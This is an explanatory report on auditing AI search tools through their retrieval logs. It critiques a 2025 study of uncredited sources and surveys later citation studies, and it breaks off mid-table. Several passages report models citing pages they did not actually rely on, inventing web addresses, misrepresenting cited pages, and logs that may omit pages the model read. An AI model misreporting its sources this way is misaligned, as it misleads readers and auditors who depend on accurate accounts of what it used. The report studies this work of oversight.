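# Auditing AI search tools through their retrieval logs: what outsiders would need to verify which sources a model read

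## How an AI search tool reads the web and what its log can record

An AI search tool answers a question by fetching web pages, passing some of their text to a language model, and showing links to some of those pages beside the answer. A language model is a program that writes using statistical patterns it learned from a large body of text. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training, so the fetched pages supply newer or more specific facts. ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity work this way, and engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

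The tool usually fetches more pages than it links to in its answer. The company that runs it (the provider) can keep a retrieval log, which records the queries, pages and later steps behind an answer. An outside auditor, such as a publisher, researcher or regulator with no control over the provider's systems, sees only the finished answer and whatever part of the log the provider discloses.

### From question to cited answer

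The model first judges whether a search would help and, if so, turns the user's question into one or more queries. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

An AI search tool can drastically rewrite a user's question before searching. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet service to OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano 13 times. The model split a question into about four keyword-style queries, kept 43% of the question's words, and added a brand the user had not named to 28% of the queries. When the same question was run twice on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7%. An auditor who repeats the question will therefore trigger a different search,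 and only the query text saved at the time shows what the tool looked for.

A search system matches the queries against an index (a stored copy of pages that a crawler collected earlier) or accesses the live web. OpenAI lets developers allow live access or restrict the tool to cached or indexed results. Because pages change, a web address alone is not enough to establish which text the tool received.

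Next the system ranks the results and drops some of them. In Chen and Koudas's replay, the search pooled the results of its several queries into one ranked list. The model cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. A system can also rank sections of a page. Bratseth, on the blog of the search-software company Vespa, quotes Perplexity on the need to judge the relevance of a document's separate sections as well as the whole.

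The tool may then open some pages to read more than the short extract in the search result. For OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, the log records opening a page and searching within it as separate actions.

The next step, putting text into the model's context, matters most for an audit and is the one outsiders see least. The context is the text the model is given when it writes its answer, and a page counts as consumed if some of its text gets there. Tools differ considerably in what they include. In the basic version of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, every search result goes into the context. In newer versions, the company's model, Claude, first writes and runs a small program to filter the results. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports that this improved performance by an average of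 11% on two tests of difficult web research while cutting the input text by 24%. The system may therefore fetch a full page while the model reads only two lines of it, or nothing. Filtering also complicates the definition of "consumed". If the program averages the prices on ten pages and passes on only the average, none of the pages' text reaches the context, even though all ten shaped the answer.

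Finally, the model writes the answer and the tool attaches citations. In Google's example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The model runs two queries, and the response includes two sources and a list linking each sentence of the answer to one or both of them.

A model can repeat these steps, searching again after it has read some pages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, extracted the queries, pages and citations from the stream of events that ChatGPT's website receives while it answers. In the ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking setting, 71.3% of runs used the search tool more than once. The share of queries restricted to a named website rose from 25.1% in the first round to 54.7% in later rounds. A log that combines the rounds doesn't show which result prompted which further search.

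### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether a heat pump can keep a house warm at minus 20 degrees. The page counts in this table are invented.

| Step | Pages left (invented) | What a log kept at this step would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes three queries | none yet | The question, the text and order of the queries, the time, the model's name and version |
| The search returns results | 40 | Each page's address and title, the query that found it, whether it came from an index or the live web |
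| The system ranks and filters | 20 | Each page's position or relevance score, and which pages the filter removed |
| The tool opens pages | 12 | Each attempt to fetch a page, whether it succeeded, and the text that came back |
| Selected text enters the context | 6 | The exact passages given to the model, in order |
| The model writes, and the tool attaches citations | 3 | The answer, each link, and the sentence it belongs to |

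The log should record the model's name because providers can switch models without notice. Two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions fell back to a different model after 14 and 16 successful runs. The log should also record the order of the passages, which can alter the citations. When Chen and Koudas gave the model behind their ChatGPT tests the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last.

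An auditor can also reach different conclusions about the same tool behavior depending on the step at which the provider records its log. A 2025 audit of real answers counted uncredited pages by subtracting the cited pages from the logged pages. For the heat-pump answer, which cites three pages, this method gives 37 uncredited pages if the log lists search results, nine if it lists opened pages, three if it lists the pages in the context, and none if it lists only the cited pages.

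Real counts show a similar narrowing from candidate pages to cited pages. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant averaged 1.45 queries, 23.5 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages per answer. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 11.8 queries and 73.5 candidates but cited only 7.8 pages, though the comparison is rough because the Thinking runs covered fewer questions. The cited figures are also somewhat high because they include supporting pages attached to a chosen reference, which the user may never see listed separately. Chen and Koudas counted 26 pages consulted and three cited for an average question. Neither study could count the pages whose text entered the model's context.

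### Four things an auditor may want to know

An auditor who asks whether a tool used a page may be asking whether the search step retrieved the page, whether the model read any of its text, whether that text influenced the answer, or whether the answer credited the page. These questions can have different answers for the same page, and each requires different evidence.

Credit is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the cited links. Checking retrieval requires a list of search results. In Chen and Koudas's main replay, all 22,315 cited addresses were among the pages that the model's own searches had returned. Checking consumption requires a record of the context itself, because a page's presence in the search results doesn't establish that the model consumed it.

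A list of pages cannot show which ones influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the cited page supports the sentence, from faithful ones, where the model actually relied on the page. A model can produce a fact from its training and then cite whichever page happens to agree, and in the paper's experiment up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports a lower rate for small open models, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The rate for its baseline model was 2.9% on questions answered from ordinary web text, which is closer to what a search tool reads. These laboratory results do not give a rate for commercial products, but they show that a link is poor proof of influence.

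*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) tries to estimate a cited page's influence from outside the tool by scoring how early and how often the answer refers to the page and how much wording the two share. Perplexity cited more pages per question than ChatGPT (16.35 versus 6.88), but their mean influence score was lower (0.06 versus 0.27). Shared wording is weak evidence of reliance, for the reason Wallat and colleagues give. The score also covers only cited pages, so it misses any page that shaped the answer but was not linked.

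Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT's model named a brand the user had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand. They attribute this to the model's memory, and some evidence supports them. When brands had equal backing from cited pages, those the model already associated with the question had 5.8 times the odds of a mention. But the model could also have read about the brand on a page it did not cite. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of what the model read.

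Publishers, researchers, regulators and readers need different answers. A publisher seeking a link cares about credit, while one seeking payment for use has to show at least that the model consumed its content, and perhaps that the content influenced the answer. In June 2025 the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action over its use of BBC content. Chen and Koudas write that publishers' visibility now depends on retrieval and model knowledge that publishers cannot observe. Researchers want the whole sequence, because they cannot tell from the answer alone whether a page was passed over during the search or during the writing. A regulator enforcing a disclosure rule would need records of answers given to real users, since a tool might behave differently under test. A reader who clicks a link to check a claim is relying on faithfulness but cannot test it.

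### Completeness and integrity

A log can settle the questions of retrieval, consumption and credit only if it has two properties. Completeness means that the log omits nothing it claims to cover. Integrity means that nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. (Influence needs an experiment as well, but the experimenter has to know the full context before altering any of it.)

Completeness and integrity can fail separately. If the system in the heat-pump example records only four of the six pages in the context and then protects that record perfectly, the log has integrity but is incomplete, and a publisher whose page was left out will find no trace of it. If the system records all six and someone later deletes those two entries, the log was complete but has lost its integrity. In both cases the auditor sees the same four addresses and cannot tell from them that any are missing.

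Completeness also depends on what the log is meant to cover, which providers do not always state precisely. OpenAI describes its list of sources both as all the addresses retrieved during a search and as those "the model consulted when forming its response". In the terms used here, the first description refers to retrieved pages, but the second could easily be read as referring to consumed pages. An auditor needs to know which one OpenAI means before calling a missing source an omission.

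Outsiders can occasionally detect an omission. Jiang and colleagues could recover the search queries for only 1,339 of their 1,600 runs of ChatGPT 5.3 Instant, because the stream did not contain them for the rest. They could count those gaps because every run that searched must have had a query. Missing pages are much harder to notice because nobody outside knows how many pages a run must have had.

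### Why a provider may hold records back

The best-documented obstacle is contractual. Some AI search tools buy their results from another company, and Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (November 2025 version) govern one such arrangement. They forbid customers to copy, store, cache or archive the output, which includes search results and third-party content, or to build a database of it or redistribute it. A customer who kept page-by-page results for an auditor would therefore risk breaching the contract. The parallel enterprise edition of the terms permits some storage as part of the customer's own work, but still forbids building a database of results or redistributing them. In the customised version of the service, Microsoft lets developers see only the answer and its cited links, not the raw content that Bing returns. Those developers could not provide a full log,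 so an auditor would have to go to Microsoft.

The same contracts also protect commercial secrets. They forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use it to build a competing database, and ranked results in bulk would help a customer do either. Chen and Koudas found that the match between pages and queries explained little of the order of ChatGPT's list, and they attributed the rest to signals they could not observe. Relevance scores for millions of queries would make those signals easier to infer.

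Publishing retrieval logs could also make AI answers easier to manipulate. An industry already advises companies on how to get their pages into these answers, and a log of queries and rankings would be valuable to it. In Chen and Koudas's data, how often and how high the search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while everything they measured on the page itself explained 2.8%. Google treats creating separate pages for every variation of a search, including the model's own rewritten queries, as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. With a published list of those queries, spammers would know what to write, though Google's guide does not give this as a reason for keeping logs private.

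Privacy matters most when the log comes from real users. Microsoft's Bing terms allow it to collect a user's IP address, the requests, the time of each and the results returned. The terms also make Microsoft and its customer separately responsible under European data protection law for any personal data in those records. Releasing the records in full would expose what identifiable people had asked. Privacy is much less of a concern when an auditor submits the questions. Chen and Koudas used questions written for the clients of a monitoring platform, so their replay logs contain no private searches.

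## An audit of 14,000 search answers from 2025

The method of subtracting cited pages from logged pages comes from a 2025 working paper by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, for the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in the US. They compared the pages listed in retrieval logs with the pages credited in 13,929 answers from 11 search models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. In 2026, Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with the same data and estimates in *Data & Policy*.

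The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 models, all since superseded: four variants of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Google's Gemini (2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and five of Perplexity's Sonar. The figures describe only those models, so the study is now useful mainly as an example of auditing how search tools credit sources, using the logs that providers choose to disclose.

### How Search Arena captured the logs

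The answers come from Search Arena, a public website where a visitor types a question, two unnamed search models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer. The paper *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the full collection of 24,069 conversations with 11,650 users in 136 countries, gathered between 18 March and 8 May 2025. Strauss and colleagues used an earlier release with two answers to each of about 7,000 questions from 3,642 users.

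The site sent each question to the provider's public API, the interface through which outside software uses a model, and stored the response, including the answer, the addresses of retrieved pages and, for some models, the reasoning text. The "log" in this audit is therefore the part of the provider's own record that the API returned. Search Arena could not see inside the providers' systems, so it could not check whether a list of pages was complete.

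The site got round the privacy problem by having visitors accept terms that allowed it to release their conversations under an open licence and by using an automatic tool to search the text for personal identifiers, such as email addresses. The tool flagged about 2% of conversations.

The data do not fully represent ordinary AI search. Visitors knew they were testing search models, and Miroyan and colleagues classed only 19.3% of their prompts as simple factual lookups. Arena, the organisation that runs the site (then called LMArena), also notes that OpenAI's search API differs from the search feature in ChatGPT, so findings about GPT-4o here concern a service sold to developers. Arena had collected over 11,000 votes but released only the 7,000 or so cast after it had agreed with each provider how that provider's citations would look on screen. This restriction is relevant to the Gemini result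 discussed below.

### What counted as a logged page and as a citation

For each answer, Strauss and colleagues computed:

attribution gap = distinct pages in the log − distinct logged pages cited in the answer

The audit found that the dataset's ready-made variables did not separate logged pages from cited pages well enough, so it rebuilt both counts from the raw records. A citation counted only if it appeared in the text of the answer and led to a page in the log. The audit discarded numbered references that led to no logged page ("hallucinated" citations) and web addresses missing from the log (ungrounded citations).

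| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages logged | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no logged page | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no counted citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no counted citation, among those with logged pages | 2% | 88% | 9% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its counts, because an answer with no logged page cannot have a counted citation. Strauss and colleagues report that 30% of all answers provided no citation, but just over half of those answers had no logged page to credit. Gemini produced about 70% of the uncited answers that did have a logged page. Among GPT-4o and Sonar answers that listed at least one page, only 6% cited none.

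The paper is also inconsistent about how common a gap is. It says that "most answers are perfectly attributed" when introducing its statistical model, but reports a gap in 61% of answers and none in 39%. The 39% overstates how often the tools credited everything they read, because it includes answers with no logged pages, which have a gap of zero by definition. About 23% of all answers in the sample had logged pages and credited every one.

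The gap is a count of pages read but not credited only if the model read every logged page. Strauss and colleagues openly assume that it did. They treat each logged address as relevant, assuming the provider has already removed irrelevant results, and they use "consume", "read" and "search" interchangeably. The data provide no way to test this assumption. As the heat-pump example showed, the size of the gap depends on the step at which the provider keeps its log. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity may have kept their logs at different steps, so Sonar's ten pages and GPT-4o's two may be counts of different things.

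In the journal version, the authors acknowledge that this error can go either way. Logs may include marginal results that the model did not use, which inflates the gap, or omit pages that it did use, which shrinks the gap. The authors call the net direction ambiguous and think it probably varies between providers. This is an important concession, because an error that varies between providers can make them rank differently even if their true gaps are the same.

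The authors introduced a smaller error when they removed duplicates by cutting the parameters from each web address, so that example.com/?tracking_id=23222 became example.com. That works for tracking codes, but many sites use parameters to identify the page. YouTube's standard video addresses, for instance, differ only in a code after the question mark, so two videos are counted as one page. If a log lists two videos and the answer cites one of them, the true gap is one but the computed gap is zero. Merging pages this way can lower the gap but never raise it. Sonar's gap is the most likely to be too low, because Arena found that Perplexity's models frequently cited YouTube.

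The authors call the gap "ecosystem exploitation", and their short summary, the Social Science Research Council's *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), uses the phrase "unpaid bill". "Ecosystem exploitation" goes beyond what they measured, because a count of uncited links does not show that a page influenced the answer, that its publisher lost a visit or that anyone owed the publisher money. They apply the term both to tools that list pages without crediting them and to tools that answer from training without searching, so a tool can avoid the charge only by searching and then citing every page it lists.

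Tim O'Reilly, one of the authors, founded the publisher O'Reilly Media and chairs its board. The journal version declares that policies on online attribution may indirectly affect the company's business, and states that the company had no role in the study's design, data collection or analysis. The authors have published their code and cleaned data, so readers can recompute the counts.

### A two-stage model of the gap

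Medians do not allow for differences in topic or in the length of answers. To compare the three families on similar questions, Strauss and colleagues fitted a hurdle model, which first estimates whether there is any gap and then how large it is if there is one. Writing G for the gap:

expected gap = P(G > 0) × E[G | G > 0]

The first factor is the probability of any gap, and the second is the average size of the gap among answers that have one. The first stage estimates the probability from the model family, the topic of the question (one of 12) and the length of the answer. The second stage uses only answers with a gap. It describes the size with a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts that vary more widely than simple random events would. If p is the probability of any gap and f is the ordinary negative binomial distribution with mean λ, then:

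P(G = 0) = 1 − p

P(G = g) = p × f(g) / (1 − f(0)), for g = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The second stage excludes zeros, so dividing the probabilities of the remaining counts by 1 − f(0) makes them sum to 1. The second stage also accounts for the number of logged pages.

The authors then used the fitted model to predict the gap for one standard case, a current-affairs question with five logged pages and an answer of 2,089 characters.

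| Standard question | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, in pages | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 0.23 | 2.80 to 3.28 | 2.99 to 3.25 |
| Probability of any gap, as reported | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Probability of any gap, from the appendix coefficients | 8% | 67% | 91% |

Strauss and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's tiny gap to incomplete logs. For Gemini and Sonar, they conclude that the average answer leaves about three relevant websites uncited. The intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but they do not account for errors in the logs or in the counting of citations, which are the main reasons to doubt the figures.

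"Average" is misleading for Sonar because the standard question fixes the log at five pages, and at that length Sonar and Gemini look almost the same. In Sonar's actual answers, the median log held ten pages and the median gap was five.

The reported probabilities of 99.3% for Sonar and 70.3% for Gemini look wrong, though the mistake does not affect the expected gaps. An answer needs at least one logged page to have a gap, and 2% of Sonar's answers and 34% of Gemini's had none, so across all topics at most 98% and 66% of their answers can have had a gap. These limits alone would not refute the reported figures, because a current-affairs question could lie somewhat above the average. But the coefficients in the paper's appendix, applied to the same standard question, give the lower figures in the last row of the table. Dividing those lower figures by 1 − f(0) gives the reported numbers. The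 software used for the analysis can return this ratio in place of a probability, and the paper appears to have labelled the ratio as a probability. The expected gaps are unaffected because the ratio multiplied by λ equals the true probability multiplied by the true average size.

Among answers with a gap, each extra logged page raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%, and doubling the answer's length lowered it by about 11%. The first effect follows partly from how the gap is defined, since every page added to a log widens the gap by one unless the answer cites it.

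The choice of model is debatable too. A zero-inflated model fitted the data better in the authors' test, but they kept the hurdle model because they found it easier to interpret and closer to how citation works. The zero-inflated model lets zeros arise in two ways, which suits these data well. An answer can have no gap because the tool logged nothing or because it credited everything it logged. The hurdle model groups these answers together, although a publisher would regard them very differently.

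Strauss and colleagues also misstate a result about topics. They write that shopping questions have attribution gaps 76% larger than other categories, and the journal version uses shopping as its leading case for sharing revenue with publishers. The 76% appears to come from the first stage of the model, where the coefficient for shopping is 0.567 and e^0.567 is 1.76. That is a 76% rise in the odds of having any gap, compared with questions about computer science and software, not a 76% rise in the gap's size. For Gemini, the predicted gap is 3.51 pages on shopping questions and 2.89 on software questions. For Sonar, the gap is slightly smaller on shopping questions, at 3.66 pages compared with 3.72. Only GPT-4o's gap doubles, from 0.17 of a page on software questions to 0.35 on shopping questions.

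### Citation efficiency

The study's second analysis uses the fact that two models answered every question. For each of the 11 models in turn, Strauss and colleagues took all the pairs in which it appeared and fitted a straight line:

difference in citations = constant + β × difference in logged pages + adjustments for answer length, topic and opponent

Each difference is the chosen model's count minus its opponent's. Because both models answered the same question, anything about the question that affects both counts equally cancels out. The paper calls the slope β "citation efficiency" and interprets it as the number of extra citations a model gives for each extra page it opens. On that interpretation, a model with a slope of 0.4 that opens ten more pages will give about four more citations.

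The slopes run from 0.19 for Sonar Pro with a large search context (a setting that controls how much web content the model receives) to 0.45 for the reasoning version with the same setting. Giving GPT-4o the user's country raised its slope from 0.39 to 0.43, for reasons Strauss and colleagues could not identify. Slopes varied more within each company's product range than between companies. The researchers conclude from this that a low rate of credit results from design choices and that weak performers could be improved to match the best.

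The slope cannot support that reading, because it mixes the chosen model's behaviour with that of its opponents. Suppose there were only two models, A and B. Calculating the differences from B's side instead of A's reverses the sign of both, and the slope stays exactly the same. The two models would get the same efficiency score however differently they behaved. In this invented example, A cites every page it logs and B cites none:

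| Question | Pages A logs (and cites) | Pages B logs (cites none) | A minus B, logged | A minus B, cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The best-fitting line through these three points has a slope of 0.5, so both models would score 0.5, even though A's own rate is one citation per page and B's is zero. With 11 models, the scores are no longer identical because each model meets a different mix of opponents, but each score still combines the model's own rate with its opponents' rates. The adjustment for opponents does not remove this problem, because it lets the line's height vary by opponent but keeps one slope for all of them.

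The published scores contain this kind of anomaly. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks third of the 11 with a slope of 0.43, and the authors list it among the best in class. Yet they count only 196 Gemini answers with any citation. Even if all of those came from 2.0 Flash, more than four-fifths of its answers would have had none, so its high score must come largely from the models it was compared with. GPT-4o shows the reverse. Its logged and cited pages almost always match, so its own rate should be close to one, but its four variants score between 0.25 and 0.43.

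A high slope does not mean many citations, either. Sonar Pro with the large search context has the lowest slope, though Arena counted two to three times as many citations in its answers as in Gemini's. Miroyan and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to cite fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning, perhaps because they filter out irrelevant pages first. Moving to the reasoning version of Sonar more than doubles efficiency by the audit's measure, but publishers might get fewer links from it.

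The same problem affects the comparisons within and between companies. Every pair of answers enters two of the 11 regressions, once from each side, so the 11 slopes are not independent. Mixing in the opponents' behaviour also shrinks the measured differences between company averages. A better regression would enter the two models' page counts separately, so that each could have its own rate. These slopes do not establish the paper's broader claim that design affects credit, though it may well be right.

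Higher citation efficiency would not necessarily mean fairer credit either, because a provider could raise it by adding links to pages that have little to do with the answer. Strauss and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages supported the text. Miroyan and colleagues did so for about 800 conversations, using a language model to compare each claim with its cited page. Visitors favoured answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29 in the model of their votes) and, almost as strongly, those with more irrelevant citations (0.27), so users might like the added links.

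### Whether Gemini really left out its sources

In the study, Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. The most likely explanation is that the sources existed but were stored outside the text the authors checked.

The Social Science Research Council's summary confirms that the study counted in-text citations. According to Google's current documentation, which covers both Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Gemini's API returns the answer as plain text and puts the source links in a separate field, so a developer has to insert them into the text. A search of the plain text would find no links even when Google had supplied them. The paper defines a citation as a page "actually cited to the user in the API response", which includes the separate field.

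There is good evidence that Search Arena inserted the links. Miroyan and colleagues describe an interface that showed both models' answers with clickable inline citations and an expandable reference list. They mention turning off Gemini's inline citations only for a separate experiment in a general chat arena, where visible links might have biased the votes. Arena also agreed on a citation style with each provider, and it showed some answers in that style and others in a standard one to test whether the style affected votes. It reports this comparison for Gemini 2.0 Flash along with the other models. The test would have been nearly pointless for Gemini if more than nine in ten of its answers had no citations to restyle.

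Arena's citation counts support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In its analysis of the release that Strauss and colleagues used, OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources, at 2 to 2.5 per answer, so Gemini's average must have been higher. If only 8% of Gemini's answers contained citations, those answers would have needed about 25 or more each to reach that average, yet Gemini's median log held four pages. But Strauss and colleagues object that the dataset's citation variables confuse logged pages with cited ones, a problem that does not affect the evidence from the interface. If Arena counted Gemini's logged pages as citations, Gemini would have a higher average than OpenAI's models regardless of what visitors saw on screen.

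The rule for discarding citations may have made matters worse. Strauss and colleagues removed numbered references that led to no logged page, which were more common in Gemini's answers than in Sonar's. Some of these references may have been invented, while others may have been genuine but had links stored where the matching procedure did not look. To tell which, someone would have to compare the stored answer, the source field and the citations displayed on the site for the Gemini records in the dataset.

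Until someone does, the 92% should not be read as the share of Gemini users who saw no sources. Gemini's median gap of four pages and its expected gap of 3.04 are also in doubt, because both would shrink if the links in the separate field counted as citations. The same problem undermines the summary's claim that Gemini "withholds citation links" about 90% of the time even when it searches. How Gemini's citations were counted does not affect the 34% of its answers with no logged page or the comparison of GPT-4o's medians with Sonar's.

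### What later studies found on newer models

Several published studies have repeated parts of the audit on newer models, and their results suggest that answers without any citation have become less common. No published study appears to have repeated the whole audit on these models.

A larger study, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Of the 112,000 answers, 7.2% had no citation. The 2025 audit found 30%, but it used different questions, and Seo and colleagues chose forums on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, where a tool has good reason to search. The study did not count the pages that models retrieved but left uncited, so its data can't be used to measure the attribution gap. Unlike the 2025 audit, it tested whether citations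 matched the cited pages. Of the 761,495 citations that could be checked, 30.6% misrepresented the page, so a tool could close its attribution gap completely and still credit pages for things they do not say.

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) studied the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview (the generated summary above Google's search results) in June and July 2026. Seven annotators put mental health questions to the three products and recorded every source link they could see, whether in the text, behind a button or in a list at the end. Of 380 answers from each product, 14.5% from ChatGPT, 7.1% from AI Overview and 0.3% from Perplexity had no citation. AI Overview is a different product from the Gemini API, so its 7.1% does not directly contradict the 92%, but it does show how a Google tool performs when auditors count the links users can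 see.

The same researchers ran a parallel test through the companies' APIs, which is closer to the 2025 set-up. In that test, 19.8% of answers had no citation, compared with 7.3% across the three consumer products. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ran a search for 88.2% of its answers, while 66% of answers from the two 2025 Gemini models had a logged page. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini ran a search for 50.3% of its answers, while 76% of GPT-4o answers had a logged page. Sonar ran a search for every answer. These shares come from a narrow set of health questions, some of which a model may be able to answer from training.

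The two studies of ChatGPT described earlier provide the nearest figures for the gap in newer models. Subtracting their average counts gives a gap of about 17 pages for ChatGPT 5.5 Instant in Jiang and colleagues' data and about 23 in Chen and Koudas's. The 2025 audit put GPT-4o's expected gap at 0.18. OpenAI's newer models may simply retrieve many more pages than GPT-4o did, but both later studies also used fuller records of the search than the list of addresses that Search Arena received from OpenAI's API in 2025.

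## GPT-4o's near-perfect score and the problem of filtered logs

GPT-4o appeared to give the fairest credit of the three model families in the 2025 audit. Its logs listed a median of two pages and its answers cited a median of two, with a reported chance of only 10.5% of any gap between them. But Strauss and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o "(likely) withholds relevant results from its own logs", which would prevent auditors from seeing pages the model read but did not cite.

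The log probably left out uncited pages, as the paper claims. But one of the paper's two main pieces of evidence is weak, and OpenAI's documentation suggests a more ordinary explanation than a trimmed log.

### What GPT-4o's log contained

Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to addresses missing from its log. They call this share high, but their main text doesn't give the corresponding share for Gemini or Sonar. They also tried OpenAI's search in the ChatGPT interface and saw "far more website visits" there, but they describe this testing as limited and give no counts.

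A developer noticed the same difference in a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Getting the real sources from API*. The developer complained that the API returned only the addresses present in the answer, which were not necessarily the sources behind it, while ChatGPT in the browser seemed to list more. The developer did not want to ask the model for its sources, in case it made some up. That caution was reasonable, since Agent Ecosystem Testing, an independent project that tests how AI tools handle web content, found that models often reported more sources than there were links in their answers.

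The GPT-4o search models ran through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI says returns the answer's text plus annotations "with a list of cited URLs". Agent Ecosystem Testing's *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* confirms that the interface does not list all the pages consulted. If Search Arena had nothing else to store for GPT-4o, the model's log was only a list of citations, and the audit was comparing those citations with themselves. The small gap from a perfect score could come from annotated links that the audit failed to match in the text.

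OpenAI's current documentation uses a later model as its example, so it does not directly prove what the API returned in spring 2025. But it is consistent with both the forum complaint and the near-perfect match between logged and cited pages. It also changes the accusation, because a company that labels a list "cited URLs" has not disguised it as a record of everything the model read, even though an auditor learns as little from that list as from a trimmed log.

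If this explanation is correct, the audit's claim that 24% of GPT-4o answers skipped the search is also unreliable, because the model may have searched even when the citation list is empty. GPT-4o produced 1,242 (57%) of the 2,179 answers that the audit describes as involving no website visits.

### Rival explanations

No single explanation covers all three of the audit's observations: the match between logged and cited pages, the citations missing from the log, and the larger number of pages shown in ChatGPT.

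| Explanation | Logged and cited pages match | 7% of citations are missing from the log | ChatGPT shows more pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log lists only cited pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model reproduced addresses from its training | No | Yes | No |
| The log and the answer wrote the same address differently | No | Yes | No |
| The API and ChatGPT ran different searches | Only if the API search found very few pages | No | Yes |

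Strauss and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a filter removed uncited pages from the log. Such a filter would leave every cited page in place, so the hypothesis does not predict the 7% of cited pages missing in the top row. They suggest that the filter may have been too strict and removed some cited pages as well, but they also accept that the model may have cited web addresses it learned in training.

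If GPT-4o did reproduce addresses from training, we would expect some of them never to have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 387 addresses cited by one of the GPT-4o search models that Search Arena used. About 34 (8.8%) did not work, and none of those had a copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. An outdated search index would probably return at least some pages that once existed. For OpenAI's deep research agent, which browses at length before writing a report, 65% of the broken addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues say the GPT-4o pattern is consistent with addresses that did not come from retrieval, but they cannot confirm this without seeing inside the system. The archive is also incomplete, so a missing copy does not prove that a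 page never existed.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence because it uses chat histories donated by users, which list search results as well as citations. GPT-4o cited only 17.5% of the listed results, so nobody had cut the list down to the cited pages. Even so, 7.3% of its citations were missing from the list, almost the same share as in the 2025 audit. A 7% rate can therefore arise without the kind of filtering that Strauss and colleagues suspect.

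The addresses from outside the search results also tended to belong to popular websites, as one would expect if the model had learned them in training. But made-up addresses probably account for only a minority of the missing citations, because only 1% to 2% of cited addresses appeared to be made up across the platforms that Amani and colleagues studied. Most of the other missing citations could be real addresses that the model learned in training, or pages that the search returned but the histories omitted.

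Mismatched addresses between the log and the answer are harder to rule out. Even with the parameters stripped, a redirect or an extra "www" could make one page look like two. Each mismatch would produce one ungrounded citation and one logged page that seemed uncited. GPT-4o averages 2 to 2.5 citations per answer by Arena's count, so 7% is roughly 0.14 to 0.18 ungrounded citations per answer, close to the expected gap of 0.18. The figures cover different sets of questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Someone could test the mismatch explanation by comparing each ungrounded citation in the public dataset with the uncited pages logged for the same answer.

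The citation list can also fail for technical reasons. In another forum thread, *Web Search API*, a developer using OpenAI's o3 model found that asking for output in a fixed format emptied the list, even though the model had searched. Search Arena used default settings, so this fault probably did not affect it.

The comparison with ChatGPT is weak evidence of filtering because, as Miroyan and colleagues warned, OpenAI's search API and ChatGPT's search feature were different products. According to a reply in the forum thread, the browser version gave different answers and sources. ChatGPT may have searched more. Later data make it less likely that API searches inherently return few results. When Amani and colleagues ran GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model from March 2026, through a newer API, it returned 35.3 results and cited 3.8 pages per response. But that does not show how many pages GPT-4o retrieved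 a year earlier.

A list restricted to cited pages would explain why almost every page in GPT-4o's log was also in its answer, and none of these alternatives readily does. The 7% needs a separate explanation, and web addresses memorized in training probably account for some of it.

### Why the missing pages cannot be counted

Two hypothetical tools give identical answers citing pages 1 and 2. One read only those pages and the other read twelve, but both disclose a log listing only the cited pages.

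| | Tool that consumed two pages | Tool that consumed twelve pages |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed pages | 1 and 2 | 1 to 12 |
| Cited pages | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
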